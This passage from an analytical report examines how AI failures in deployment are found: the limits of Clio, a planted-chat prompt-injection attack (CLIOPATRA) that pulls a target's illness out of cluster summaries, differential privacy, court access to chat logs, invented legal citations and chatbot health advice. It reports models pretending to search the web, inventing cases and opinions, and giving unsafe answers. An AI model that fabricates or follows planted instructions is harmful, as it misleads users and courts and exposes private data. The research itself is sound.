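If the product handles ten million conversations a day, a failure in one of every 10,000 occurs 1,000 times a day, but the researcher would almost certainly never see a cluster for it. The minimum number of accounts can also hide a failure that repeatedly affects the same few people, because someone who has the same bad conversation 60 times still counts as one account.

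A larger sample, of a million conversations, would contain about 100 of the one-in-10,000 cases and, at the 2024 estimate, cost less than $500 to process. But the assumption that the wrong answers form their own cluster is optimistic, because Clio usually groups conversations by what the user asked for. The wrong notice periods would be mixed with correct answers about tenancies. If 25 of the 1,000 conversations in a cluster about ending a lease contained wrong answers, Clio would still describe the cluster as users wanting advice about ending a lease.

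GPT-5.1's pretended web searches would probably go undetected in the same way. The summary "the user asked about monthly mortgage repayments" fits a real search and a fake one equally well. At the later rate of 35 per 100,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 88 cases, enough to pass a minimum of 50, but they would be scattered across topics such as mortgages and exchange rates.

A researcher can instead ask Clio about Claude's answers, for example whether Claude disagreed with the user or corrected itself. Clusters might then form around a failure. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that this method easily reports failures that did not happen. If a researcher asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one even for conversations in which it behaved well. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly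 favour names that describe harm, so ordinary agreement may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

Anthropic advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is. Its published accuracy figures are for topics, and it had not validated questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions in the same way. It recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories, including an option such as "nothing notable" when the question is about harm. Claude then acts as a grader and can make the same mistakes as other graders. Researchers using Clio also cannot open a conversation to check whether its label is right.

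In the pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had distorted them, and it admits that such errors are "hard to catch".

### An attack with planted chats

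Critics in computer security worry instead that Clio reveals too much in its summaries. Its protections depend largely on models that follow instructions, and anyone with an account can put instructions into a chat. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built an attack that exploits this weakness and tested it on their own copy of Clio.

Suppose an attacker knows that a 47-year-old man with a cough has asked Claude about his health, and wants to find out what illness the man has. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 chats that mention the man's age, sex and symptom. These chats also instruct the model that writes the cluster's description to name the illness. If the man's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise, the cluster is too small and Clio discards it. The attacker can therefore use the minimum,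 which is meant to hide individuals, to detect whether the man's conversation is in the cluster.

The researchers invented 100 patients and placed each one's conversation among 1,000 chats from WildChat. When Clio ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack named the right disease for 39 patients, compared with 22 for guesses based on age, sex and one symptom, without Clio's output. A more cautious version, which could decline to answer, named a disease for 17 patients and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the cautious attack on a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of open models that Anthropic had not designed its prompts for.

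The attack became less effective as the sample grew. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 2% of patients on Claude models, though it still made no mistakes. A privacy system is supposed to protect everyone in the sample, so even this small share matters.

Across all the model families, the attack extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions. Clio's auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them a perfect score. In Anthropic's own test, the auditor had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 examples, which included names, addresses and financial details. But it apparently treated an age, a sex and a common illness as harmless, although together they can identify someone to a person who already knows a little about them.

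Anthropic had meanwhile commissioned its own test, giving privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify a user from the pilot's clusters. They could not, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and the chats would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn of a study in advance, and that malicious users already send very large numbers of chats.

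Random sampling probably protects people more than this exchange suggests, because it also applies to the target. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000. An attacker who plants 49,000 chats can expect about 49 of them in the sample, but a target with only one conversation has a one-in-1,000 chance of being included. Someone who writes to Claude about an illness every day is at greater risk.

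Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, mainly so that clusters cannot reveal which software tools people use. This should improve privacy in general, but it will hide more failures. In the tenancy example, raising the minimum from 50 to 200 would hide even the one-in-5,000 failure.

### Urania and differential privacy

Before the attack appeared, Google researchers proposed a stricter method in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They objected that nobody can state exactly what Clio guarantees, because its protection depends on how well a model follows its prompt. Their system has a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Peter Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio, so the attack comes partly from a designer of a competing method, although its results can still be sound.

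Take two collections of conversations, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

The procedure would be almost as likely to publish the same result if any one person's conversation were left out. One conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

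Urania adds random noise to the positions of cluster centres, cluster sizes and keyword counts. If 12 conversations in a cluster concern insurance, the system might report 11 or 14, so an observer cannot tell whether a thirteenth person was involved. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Another model writes the cluster's description from the keywords that are most frequent after the noise is added, without access to the conversations. An instruction planted in a chat therefore cannot make the second model reveal a phrase that is not on the list.

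Urania loses a lot of detail in exchange. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those of a simplified Clio. Urania covered 91% of the simplified Clio's topics with no noise, 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting is fairly loose in theory, because its separate parts add up to an ε of about 5, which allows a result to become almost 150 times as likely.

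Some of the descriptions missed the point of the conversation. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania filed the exchange under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When a model compared the two systems' descriptions, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, but when it scored them separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

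The Urania paper used a weak test for leaks, in which a simple detector tried to tell from the summaries whether a collection included one sensitive conversation. The detector barely worked on either system, scoring 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is a harder test. Against Clio on Claude models, every disease the cautious attacker named was correct. Against Urania, 48% were correct with ε at 25 and 65% with ε at 50. Both settings give weaker privacy than a careful company would choose.

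Differential privacy makes isolated failures hard to find, because no single conversation can noticeably change the published result, even one that contains a disastrous answer. The guarantee covers a conversation rather than a person, so it is weaker for someone who returns to the same subject many times.

Google has since used Urania. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to people's requests to make and edit images, and *SHIP* (2026), a later differentially private method, uses it as a baseline. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's research on ChatGPT use instead relies on classifiers that sort conversations into fixed categories, up to 333 per classifier, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed categories are less likely to reveal private details, but like graders they are poor at finding failures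 that nobody has described.

### Conversations outside the samples

All these methods start from the conversations that a company includes, and the exclusions are large.

| Conversations | How far they are open to study |
|---|---|
| Claude's consumer plans | In the 2024 research and the 2026 pilot |
| Claude Code users who had not agreed to share data for training | Left out of METR's study |
| Claude for teams and large companies | Left out of the 2024 research and the 2026 pilot |
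| Companies' own software that calls Claude | A subset, in safety investigations only |
| Customers with zero-retention agreements | Left out of Clio, including safety investigations |
| ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and business accounts | Left out of OpenAI's deployment study |
| Open-weight models on other people's computers | The developer receives no logs |

Conversations left out of a study can still pass through an automatic safety check, but the study's sample may give a misleading picture of failures. Businesses use models for contracts, customer service and large bodies of code, and may encounter mistakes that are rare in consumer chats. People who refuse to share their data may also have the most sensitive things to discuss.

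How long a company keeps conversations also matters, because people may discover a harm after the record is gone. According to Plushcap (2025), under terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, if users on the Free, Pro and Max plans allow the company to train on their chats, it keeps the data for five years and also uses it to improve the classifiers that detect harmful use. The terms do not cover Claude for Work or companies that build on the model. A user's choice about training therefore affects how much evidence remains for anyone investigating a failure years later.

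Failures of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest for developers to discover. When a clinic or a programmer runs such a model on their own hardware, any logs they keep belong to them. The developer can learn of a failure only when somebody reports it, publishes it or reproduces it in a test.

### Twenty million chats in court

News publishers have used a copyright case to obtain a kind of access to ChatGPT's logs that no outside researcher had in Anthropic's pilot. The New York Times, other newspapers and many authors are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission, and they wanted to see what ChatGPT tells its users. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the publishers first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed.

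In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position. It proposed to search the 20 million logs for keywords and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. It argued that the rest were irrelevant and that disclosing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

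Wang reasoned that conversations without copied text could still matter. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. The publishers need to see ChatGPT's ordinary answers, as well as those that quote an article, to judge whether it replaces newspapers.

The court called users' interest in privacy "sincere" but thought three safeguards protected it well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts how the parties handle the material. Stein also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had voluntarily sent their words to OpenAI. That is true, but few of them probably expected a newspaper's lawyers to read those words later. The users were not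 parties to the case, and OpenAI, which argued for their privacy, also had its own reasons to limit what the publishers saw.

A sample of this size would be very useful for finding failures. If it were random, a fault as common as GPT-5.4's pretended searches would appear about 7,000 times. But the publishers are looking for evidence about copyright, and the protective order prevents them from simply passing the logs to researchers who want to study wrong answers.

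The publishers and OpenAI also dispute whether the record is complete. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing, over two years, that it could search ChatGPT's output for their content. On 14 August 2026, OpenAI denied that it had violated an order to preserve evidence or misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The proposed penalties could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its own defence. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge would decide the case, which they say involves 10.8 million works, without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

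## Invented citations in court filings

Judges see some chatbot answers without asking for them, because lawyers and people who represent themselves copy them into court filings. The newspapers suing OpenAI, by contrast, had to win a ruling before they could read ChatGPT's answers in bulk. The typical mistake in these filings is a citation to a decision that no court ever made. It goes unnoticed at first, because the person who asked for supporting cases gets a neat list and sees nothing to complain about.

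A legal citation gives the volume and page, or the database number, of a decision, so anyone can check it without seeing the chatbot conversation it came from. The opposing side in a lawsuit has a reason to check, because it benefits if the case doesn't exist. A judge who learns of the mistake often records it in a public written decision. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, no opponent is looking for mistakes in it.

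### Two cases, three years apart

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York, according to the Southern District of New York's decision in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). His lawyers used ChatGPT for research, partly because their legal research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking ChatGPT for the full text could not expose the mistake, because it could invent the opinions too.

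According to *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023), the lawyers filed the citations on 1 March 2023 and the fake opinions on 25 April, so the detection lag was under eight weeks. On 22 June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Willison (2025) recalls assuming at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

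Opposing lawyers have proved less reliable at catching invented citations than *Mata* suggested. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a 2026 case before a federal appeals court in Chicago, a lawyer cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that opposing counsel missed all three errors, which the judges caught. At oral argument on 24 February, the lawyer denied using AI. The lawyer later admitted in a letter that the cases came from another brief, which nobody could locate. On 30 March the court admonished the lawyer but imposed no further penalty, because the errors were unintentional and supported a legal standard that both sides accepted.

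The opponent probably missed the invented citations because both sides accepted the point they supported, so disproving it would have gained nothing. If a chatbot invented the cases, it did so for an earlier document, and with the brief missing, nobody can say which model was responsible or how many other lawyers copied from that document.

### How far opponents can be relied on

*Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains why a sensible lawyer might not check an opponent's citations. Many of them support minor or uncontroversial points. Software can check a whole brief at once, but someone must then separate invented cases from typing errors, and the client pays for that time. Judges have started to lose patience with this reasoning. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, appeal judges rebuked two opposing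 lawyers for failing to report several false citations. One said she had not focused on the passage because "it was not our issue".

The check can also fail on both sides at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case in which both parties filed briefs that cited non-existent cases. Out-of-state lawyers had drafted the briefs. The plaintiff's local lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations in a brief that carried her signature.

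When the stakes are higher, opposing lawyers do have enough incentive to catch invented citations. In the bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings*, opposing counsel spotted invented citations in an emergency motion in April 2026 and told the filing party, which then reported itself to the court. Lawyers who uncover such problems can also receive money. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

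### Charlotin's count

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database of court cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

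The database had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025. By December it had 712, and Charlotin was finding five or six a day, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. About half a year later, the database covered 35 countries. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives 1,116 cases for the United States at that point, 173 for Canada, 74 for Australia and 59 for Britain.

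The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 2,184 cases in the database in October 2026. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 in 2026.

These records are hard for a chatbot's developer to use. In about four-fifths of the American lawyers' cases, the entry lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Only 117 entries name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and some 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Even if an entry names ChatGPT, OpenAI would not be able to use it to find the conversation or the version of the model.

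### What could make the count rise

The number of recorded cases equals the number of filings people prepare with AI, multiplied by the share of those that contain an invented citation, multiplied by the share of the faulty filings that end up in the database. The figures below are hypothetical, and each of the last four rows shows a different way for recorded cases to rise from 200 to 600.

| | AI-assisted filings | With an invented citation | Share of those recorded | Recorded cases |
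|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| More use | 3,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 600 |
| More errors | 1,000,000 | 3% | 2% | 600 |
| More checking or better recording | 1,000,000 | 1% | 6% | 600 |
| More use and checking, better tools | 4,000,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 600 |

In the last row the tools make half as many mistakes per filing and the count still triples.

Some evidence supports each explanation. Use has grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain why cases involving American lawyers are accumulating at more than twice the 2025 pace, though each person may also be using AI more. Checking has probably increased too, now that judges rebuke lawyers who don't do it.

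Better recording matters because so many cases never reach the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that courts miss many invented citations and don't mention all those they notice, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find online. The total also depends on the rules for inclusion. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British entries in October 2026, but it includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee classed 64% of the entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers, and warned that this does not show which group makes more mistakes.

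Measuring the error rate itself requires an experiment. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. A GPT-4o version from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more lesser-known cases, which take longer to verify. Part of the 2025 growth in filings with invented citations could therefore reflect worse answers as well as more users.

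The count has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*, gives some support for this. However, the underlying analysis had not been peer-reviewed and concerned academic sources rather than court decisions.

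The drop will probably shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases dated from the fourth quarter. If those figures are from the same day, at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before that quarter. Decisions also come well after the filings they discuss (nearly four months in *Mata*), so a November ruling may concern a model that people used in the summer.

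Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". His database can't show whether he is right. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio (unrelated to Anthropic's Clio), reports one known American case for every 41,000 lawsuits, based on about 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023. The company acknowledges that this counts only the hallucinations somebody caught. The 40 million also include lawsuits in which nobody used AI, so the ratio is very little help in estimating how often an AI-assisted filing is wrong.

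### References that nobody contests

In science, researchers can estimate how common invented citations are because they know how many references they checked. Maxim Topaz and colleagues searched four large databases for the titles of 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. They flagged 4,046 as fabricated, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Because the researchers put every paper through the same search, more checking cannot explain the increase. Language models seem the likely cause, but paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, may account for some of it.

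*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) covers a wider range of fields and estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Preprint and journal moderators caught only a fraction of them.

These references are about as easy to look up as a court decision, but a scientific paper has no opponent with a reason to check them. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

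### Real cases that do not support the claim

Searching for a case name exposes an invented decision, but not a false description of a real one. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a citation that misdescribes a real decision passes a check in KeyCite, which lawyers use to see whether a decision still stands, and that a quick skim may also miss the error because the case is on a related subject. To catch the error, someone has to read the decision and understand what it held.

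Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors from American cases. Invented citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The analysis covers only errors that somebody caught, and invented cases are the easiest to catch, so misrepresentations probably make up a larger share of the errors in filings than 26%. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

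In a 2026 Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The discovery should have made the lawyer distrust the rest of the draft, but he treated it as a list of mistakes to fix. He asked Claude to correct the quotations and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations in the filing that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. On 18 May he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

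Some corrections make the problem harder to see because they remove what anyone could look up and leave the false statements of law. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in Vaquill's analysis, lawyers deleted fake cases from a document but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called it a coverup. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false propositions.

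Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do the checking. They took excerpts from real briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented holdings and 53% of the wrong page references. But its overall recall of 84.4% and F1 of 55.0% imply that only about 41% of its flags were right, even though a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In an honest brief, nearly all of its warnings would be false. A few of the false alarms may have been real mistakes by human lawyers, since the agent found several in other briefs written before language models.

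It is less clear how often the tools that lawyers now pay for misrepresent a real case. Many of them use retrieval, which means they search a legal database and have the model write its answer from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which such systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates don't separate misread cases from other errors, and they may be out of date because the products have since changed. Retrieval should reduce invented cases because the tool starts from real ones, but the model can still misread them. In April 2026 another appeals court, dealing with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from the owner of Westlaw, warned that the risk remains with products from trusted legal companies.

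### An audit of answers about the news

Someone who asks a chatbot about the news has no opponent to check the answer and probably won't compare it with the reports behind it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check such answers to find out how often they are wrong. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs.

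*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and could include attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. Including minor problems, 81% of answers had a problem of some kind.

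Readers can easily mistake the 45% for the share of answers that were false, but 20% is a much closer estimate of that share. Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, which is still high.

The scoring also required judgement. A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists failures that range from invented links, which anyone can check, to an over-confident or inappropriate tone, on which careful editors might disagree. The judges worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce media laws when it published the results. Journalists are well qualified to spot a distorted news report, and these interests don't make their scores wrong, but scores from people with no stake in the outcome would be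 more convincing.

Unlike Charlotin, the broadcasters knew how many answers they had checked, so they could calculate a rate and compare it with an earlier one. ASIS International reports that, on questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 study to 37% in the broadcasters' study. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis because the assistants change so fast. Developers have since replaced the models behind the assistants, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to the answers people get now.

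## Wrong health advice and the bromide poisoning

Bad health advice from a chatbot can leave evidence in the body, whereas few people find out that a chatbot misled them about the news. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who began using sodium bromide in place of table salt after consulting ChatGPT. About three months later, the evidence turned up in a blood test. Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases published the paper on 5 August 2025.

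### From paranoia to a diagnosis

The 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of psychiatric or medical problems, at first mentioned no medicines or supplements, and seemed normal when doctors examined him. His blood did not. The laboratory reported a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the usual range of 98 to 108, and a negative anion gap. Doctors calculate this gap by subtracting two negatively charged substances in the blood from positively charged sodium:

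anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The gap is normally positive, because blood also contains negative ions that the sum leaves out. A result of −21 with normal sodium suggested that the chloride reading was wrong. The hospital's chloride test uses an electrode that also responds to bromide, a chemical relative of chloride. Poison control specialists helped the doctors work through the possible causes. Aspirin and blood fat results were normal, which left bromide poisoning, or bromism, as the most likely cause. A bromide test eventually found 1,700 milligrams per litre, about 230 times the top of the normal range.

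In his first 24 hours in hospital, the man became more paranoid, had hallucinations and tried to escape. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. The doctors held him involuntarily and treated him with fluids, salts and an antipsychotic drug. He recovered over three weeks and was still well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

The doctors had diagnosed bromism before they heard about any chatbot. Once the man was better, he mentioned recent acne, tiredness, insomnia and slight unsteadiness, which fitted the diagnosis. He also said he had read about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting chloride from his diet.

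If the patient had not told his doctors that he had consulted a language model, they could have cured him without suspecting one. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* describes another patient, an 82-year-old man with hallucinations and repeated falls. As the title indicates, his doctors diagnosed bromide toxicity but had no explanation for the bromide.

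### What the missing conversation leaves open

Eichenberger and her co-authors did not have the man's ChatGPT log, and they write that nobody will ever know exactly what he read. The account of what ChatGPT told him therefore rests on different evidence from the rest of the story.

| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| He had swallowed a lot of bromide | Blood test |
| He had used it as salt for three months | His own account |
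| ChatGPT told him that bromide can replace chloride | His own account |
| The reply probably concerned another use, such as cleaning | A remark in the case report, which may be his memory or the doctors' guess |
| The model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | The doctors' inference from the dates |
| GPT-3.5 can name bromide without a health warning | The doctors' own test |

Some news coverage was more definite than the case report about what the chatbot said. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested the patient swap sodium chloride for sodium bromide, which sounds like dietary advice.

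In their test, the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The test shows that the model could give such a reply, but not how often it would. Even if the doctors asked only once, the true rate could be as low as 5% by the usual statistical standard. The man may also have worded his question differently, or asked it after several messages about his diet that changed the answer.

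Journalists who repeated the test got different results. *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that when a 404 Media reporter asked ChatGPT the same short question on 7 August 2025, it offered sodium bromide as a substitute before asking a follow-up question. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* describes a test by Ars Technica in which ChatGPT mentioned bromide only as an option for cleaning or disinfecting. All three replies are defensible as chemistry but become dangerous when the person asking is planning meals.

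### How the case would have looked to OpenAI

Suppose the man asked one question, read a fluent list of substitutes, thanked the chatbot and closed the window, without retrying, giving a thumbs-down or sending a later message. OpenAI's telemetry would have recorded him as a satisfied user, and he probably was satisfied, since he went on to buy the bromide.

Log review might have caught the problem, depending on how the patient worded his question, but nobody now has his exact words. If he wrote that he wanted to take chloride out of his diet, a grader looking for dangerous health advice would have had a fair chance of flagging the reply. If he asked only about replacing chloride, even a chemist would have seen nothing wrong. The doctors presume that a medical professional would have asked why he wanted to know. A chatbot could ask too, but most people who ask about chloride have harmless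 reasons, and many would find the question tiresome. A chatbot that asked might well score worse in an A/B test that measured satisfaction.

The hospital that treated the poisoning also didn't have the conversation, and OpenAI may have stored it with no sign that it mattered. The article's reference number contains the year 2024, which suggests that the doctors submitted it then. If so, and if OpenAI first heard of the case when the article was published, the company's detection lag was at least ten months, with three before the man reached hospital and at least seven between then and publication.

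Live Science asked OpenAI for comment for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson pointed to the terms of service, under which ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI also said its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. The terms may help the company in court, but they poorly describe how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million users a day ask it about healthcare.

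### The Oxford trial

One case cannot show whether chatbots generally help or harm people with medical questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. They published the results as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in Nature Medicine on 9 February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Participants each handled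 up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

| At least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

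The middle row of the table shows why a developer could miss this. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and a grader that checked transcripts for a correct suggestion would pass all of those. Yet only about a third of the participants' answers included a relevant condition. Of the roughly 60 percentage points lost in total, at least 34 were lost after the right answer had appeared on the screen. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

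The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message left out information that the model needed, and in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models also made errors. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each reply would probably sound sensible to a worried person who saw only that one. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

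The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half the mistakes to user error. That seems harsh, since patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, and asking about them is part of a doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers an incomplete question without asking for the missing details skips the most informative part of a consultation.

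### Newer models and newer tests

All three models in the trial are old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days after the paper appeared, and a spokesperson, citing internal data, told The Star that current models are significantly better at health questions and make fewer of the common mistakes. That is plausible, and Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they are less sure that users will benefit. In several of their comparisons, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it were right less than 20% of the time.

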